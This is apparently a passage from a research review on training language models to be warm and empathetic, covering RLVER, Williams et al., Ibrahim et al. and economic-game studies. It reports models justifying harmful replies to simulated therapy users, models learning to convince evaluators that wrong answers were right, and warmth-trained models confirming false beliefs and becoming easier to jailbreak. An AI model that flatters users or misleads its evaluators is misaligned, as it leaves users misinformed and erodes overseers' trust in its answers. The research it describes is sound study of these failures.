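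Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to therapy users. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, although it had not been trained to write such justifications. The thoughts RLVER's models write about a user's feelings are therefore weak evidence of concern for the user. Those thoughts may help a model choose a high-scoring reply whatever its goal.

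Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama. All the users were simulated, as in RLVER. For evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study shows that people's approval can rise without the answers improving, but it concerns errors in factual and coding questions and doesn't establish that real users would reward encouragement to steal.

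### Warmth and wrong answers

A model can also become biased towards agreement without being rewarded for approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples instead of rewards.

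The researchers tested each model before and after training on questions with known answers. The original models made errors on 4 to 35 per cent of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect was 7.43 points. In the abstract, the researchers report increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each task was below 10.

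The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened when the user seemed vulnerable. In one analysis, it was 6.8 points for plain questions and 11.9 when the message also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Anger and happiness on their own made no significant difference. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), someone asks whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model's reply is yes and describes the evidence as overwhelming, while the warm model's reply refers to differing opinions.

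Fine-tuning can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the warm style, not from fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model trained on human writing may have learned this habit along with the warm tone.

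The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Wang and colleagues infer that RLVER training did little damage because scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions stayed stable, but Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models would have passed much the same check. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their model had become more willing to confirm a sad user's mistaken belief, the damage one would expect.

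Ibrahim and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The word "can" makes the new title more cautious than the old one, and later work suggests the caution is justified. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such weakness in a standard test of refusals. The two results are compatible if warm models still refuse plainly worded harmful requests but comply more often when the wording is clever.

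Cheung and Yang then rewrote the users' messages in the training data to be disagreeable and paired them with replies that stayed warm while calming the situation down. Warmth training did less damage with these examples. If training examples always pair warmth with a pleasant user, a model has little chance to learn that it can be kind to someone without giving in. At least part of the damage therefore seems to come from the choice of examples, which a designer can change.

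The models that Wang, Williams, Ibrahim and their colleagues trained all date from 2024. Models have become far more capable since then, which could make them better at detecting both when a user is mistaken and which users want to be told they are right.

### Asking a model to be warm

Training changes a model's weights and so affects every later conversation, while a prompt affects only the conversation that contains it. To compare the two, Ibrahim and colleagues gave written instructions to be warm to versions of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B that had not been trained for warmth. Errors rose again, by up to 12 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was generally smaller than after training and varied more between tasks. A company that prompts its chatbot to be friendly may therefore also make it less accurate, though it can undo the change by deleting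 the instruction.

A model prompted to act sad will write sad sentences, because it has read many of them, but its decisions may stay the same. Economic games can test for this, since the model has to choose how to divide money as well as what to say. Suppose it has 10 coins to share with a partner whose message is either neutral or sad. If it replies more kindly to the sad partner but gives 3 coins either way, the partner's sadness has changed only its wording. Giving 5 coins to the sad partner and 3 to the neutral one would show that sadness changed its generosity. Adding a cheerful partner with no money and a sad one who is rich could show whether the model responds to need or only to mood.

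*Outraged AI* (2025) examines whether a model will give up some of its own payoff to punish unfair behaviour. It focuses on emotion-like states that arise from the unfair situation itself, not from an instruction to play an angry character. An earlier study of 100 language-model agents found that those reporting stronger emotions also punished more, but it could not show that the emotion caused the punishment. *Outraged AI* adds a causal test and concludes that models put emotion ahead of their own payoff when they enforce fairness.

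Costly punishment is more than a change of wording, because the model gives up some of its own payoff. But it differs from generosity because it makes the unfair player poorer, as Hughes and colleagues' agents did when they destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, and may give the victim nothing. A model could be quick to punish on a victim's behalf without sharing any more with the victim.

The result may also depend on which model plays. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including games of cooperation, trust, fairness and negotiation. The models behaved alike in games that called for competition, but their willingness to cooperate varied by developer and by model generation. A sad message that makes one model more generous might therefore have no effect on its successor.
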